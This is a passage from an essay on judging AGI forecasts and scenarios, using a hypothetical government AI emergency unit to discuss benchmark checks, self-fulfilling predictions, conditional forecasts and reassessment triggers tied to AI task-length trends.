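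Scenario writers generally do not invite scoring either. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive" and its numerical estimates demonstrative. Some of these estimates can still be checked, including scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks that the 2025 survey also asked about, where 1 represents a strong human solution. In the slower scenarios, the score rises slightly each year from 0.75, while in Take-off, the fastest, it reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the actual score was 1.13, closer to the fastest scenario. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI started from 0.61 and the final score covered only five of the seven tasks.

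This gives the emergency unit's planners a reason to read Take-off soon. It does not make Take-off more accurate than the other scenarios in general, because one test in one year provides little evidence about who will control AI in 2030.

It would be fairer to test a scenario set by whether it improves decisions. A government could give the scenarios to half of its departments, run the same simulated emergency in all of them, and have outsiders grade the responses without knowing which departments had read the scenarios. Published evaluations of this kind are hard to find for AGI scenarios. The test would be expensive, and foresight teams have little incentive to pay for it. Until somebody does, the evidence for scenarios will come mostly from people who have used them, whereas forecasts can be judged on their public record of mistakes.

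### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it is about, as Gordon and Helmer recognised in 1964. The most familiar example in computing is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The chip industry then built its technology plans around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind unless they kept up with the curve.

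Forecasts of AGI could likewise hasten it by attracting money and researchers, and by intensifying the race to be first that worries Fisher and Severini. They can also delay AGI if they alarm governments into regulating it. An outsider usually cannot tell which effect is larger, and forecasters may not know either.

The emergency unit would make the forecasts harder to judge. Suppose forecasters give a serious AI emergency a 10 percent chance, the government builds the unit, and no emergency occurs. The forecast may have been too high, the unit may have worked, or the country may have been lucky. Critics will probably say that the money was wasted. Forecasters could avoid this confusion by giving separate probabilities for a world with the unit and a world without it, although only one of these can ever be checked.

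Scenario writers often want to change the future, so a scenario about a bad outcome could be a success if the outcome never happens. But they can use this to excuse any mistake unless they say in advance what they expect people to do differently.

### Ways to combine them

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. A team first writes several scenarios, then writes a set of precise questions about the next year or two based on each one. Forecasters' answers to these questions give an early indication of which scenario the world is moving towards.

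One question for the emergency unit might be whether AI agents will break into another company's systems at least five times in 2027. Suppose officials give a dangerous scenario a 20 percent chance, and think five or more break-ins are 60 percent likely in that scenario and 20 percent likely otherwise. If the break-ins happen, the probability of the dangerous scenario rises to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43 percent. If forecasters become more confident that the break-ins will happen, officials can start to adjust before anything has gone wrong.

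This works only if the scenarios lead to different answers in the near future, and for AI they may not. In the tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find better questions. The project asked 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and others at 0.12 percent, to look for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. Choosing questions this way would be sensible for a government too, because it avoids spending money on forecasts that would not affect any decision.

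Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to address decisions more directly. A minister deciding whether to build a unit needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an emergency with the unit and without it. A single forecast of 20 percent doesn't show how much the unit would reduce the risk. Alexander thinks AI could make conditional forecasts cheap to produce. He says specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters still scored slightly better than the ten best AI systems, but the difference was far too small to rule out chance.

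AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Governments are more likely to build an emergency unit if they already see signs of danger, so emergencies might be more common in worlds with a unit, even if the unit helps. The minister has a different question, which is what the unit would cause. To measure how well AI handles this difference, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can go back to a saved position, change one thing and play on. A game is far simpler than a country, but researchers can't replay a real year with and without the unit.

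Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was more pessimistic about prediction. In *Driving in the Dark*, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2011, he accepted that governments will keep trying to predict but argued that they should also plan for their predictions to fail. He recommended making decisions faster, postponing those that can wait, and buying equipment that can be adapted to new purposes. For the unit, this would mean hiring people with a wide range of skills and reviewing its powers every year. But flexibility costs money, and a government still needs some idea of the risk to decide how much flexibility to pay for.

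Sarma and colleagues draw on both traditions in their 2026 review for RAND. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and not to plan around a single date. Military planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because such a conflict is plausible, would have serious consequences and would take a lot of preparation. An AI emergency could meet the same three conditions. Language models drafted most of the review's text, so this advice is better judged by its reasoning than by RAND's authority. The human researchers say they corrected invented citations and overstated claims, and found no sign that the models' errors had biased the analysis in one direction.

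The review also recommends triggers for reassessment, which are observable events that would make a government reconsider its plans. Examples are AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But the review later warns against letting such indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

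The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review rather than a fixed action. But a government can postpone a review or ignore its result, which is why earlier thresholds had so little effect. It could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who must hold the review, how soon, and what money they can spend immediately.

A trigger also has to allow time for preparation. If several weeks of work means at least 80 hours, the best public models would go from 27 hours to that threshold by about May 2027 on METR's November trend. If the unit takes a year to build, a government that starts then will not have it ready until 2028.

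To have the unit ready when AI can complete 80-hour tasks, the government would have to start a year earlier. At the current pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year, so work should have started at 8 hours, which the best models had passed by early 2026. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it should have started at about 24 hours, which they have also passed. These estimates count tasks that AI completes half the time, and success at software does not by itself create an emergency. But a government that accepts the 80-hour trigger and needs a year to prepare has no reason to wait for it before building at least the general unit.
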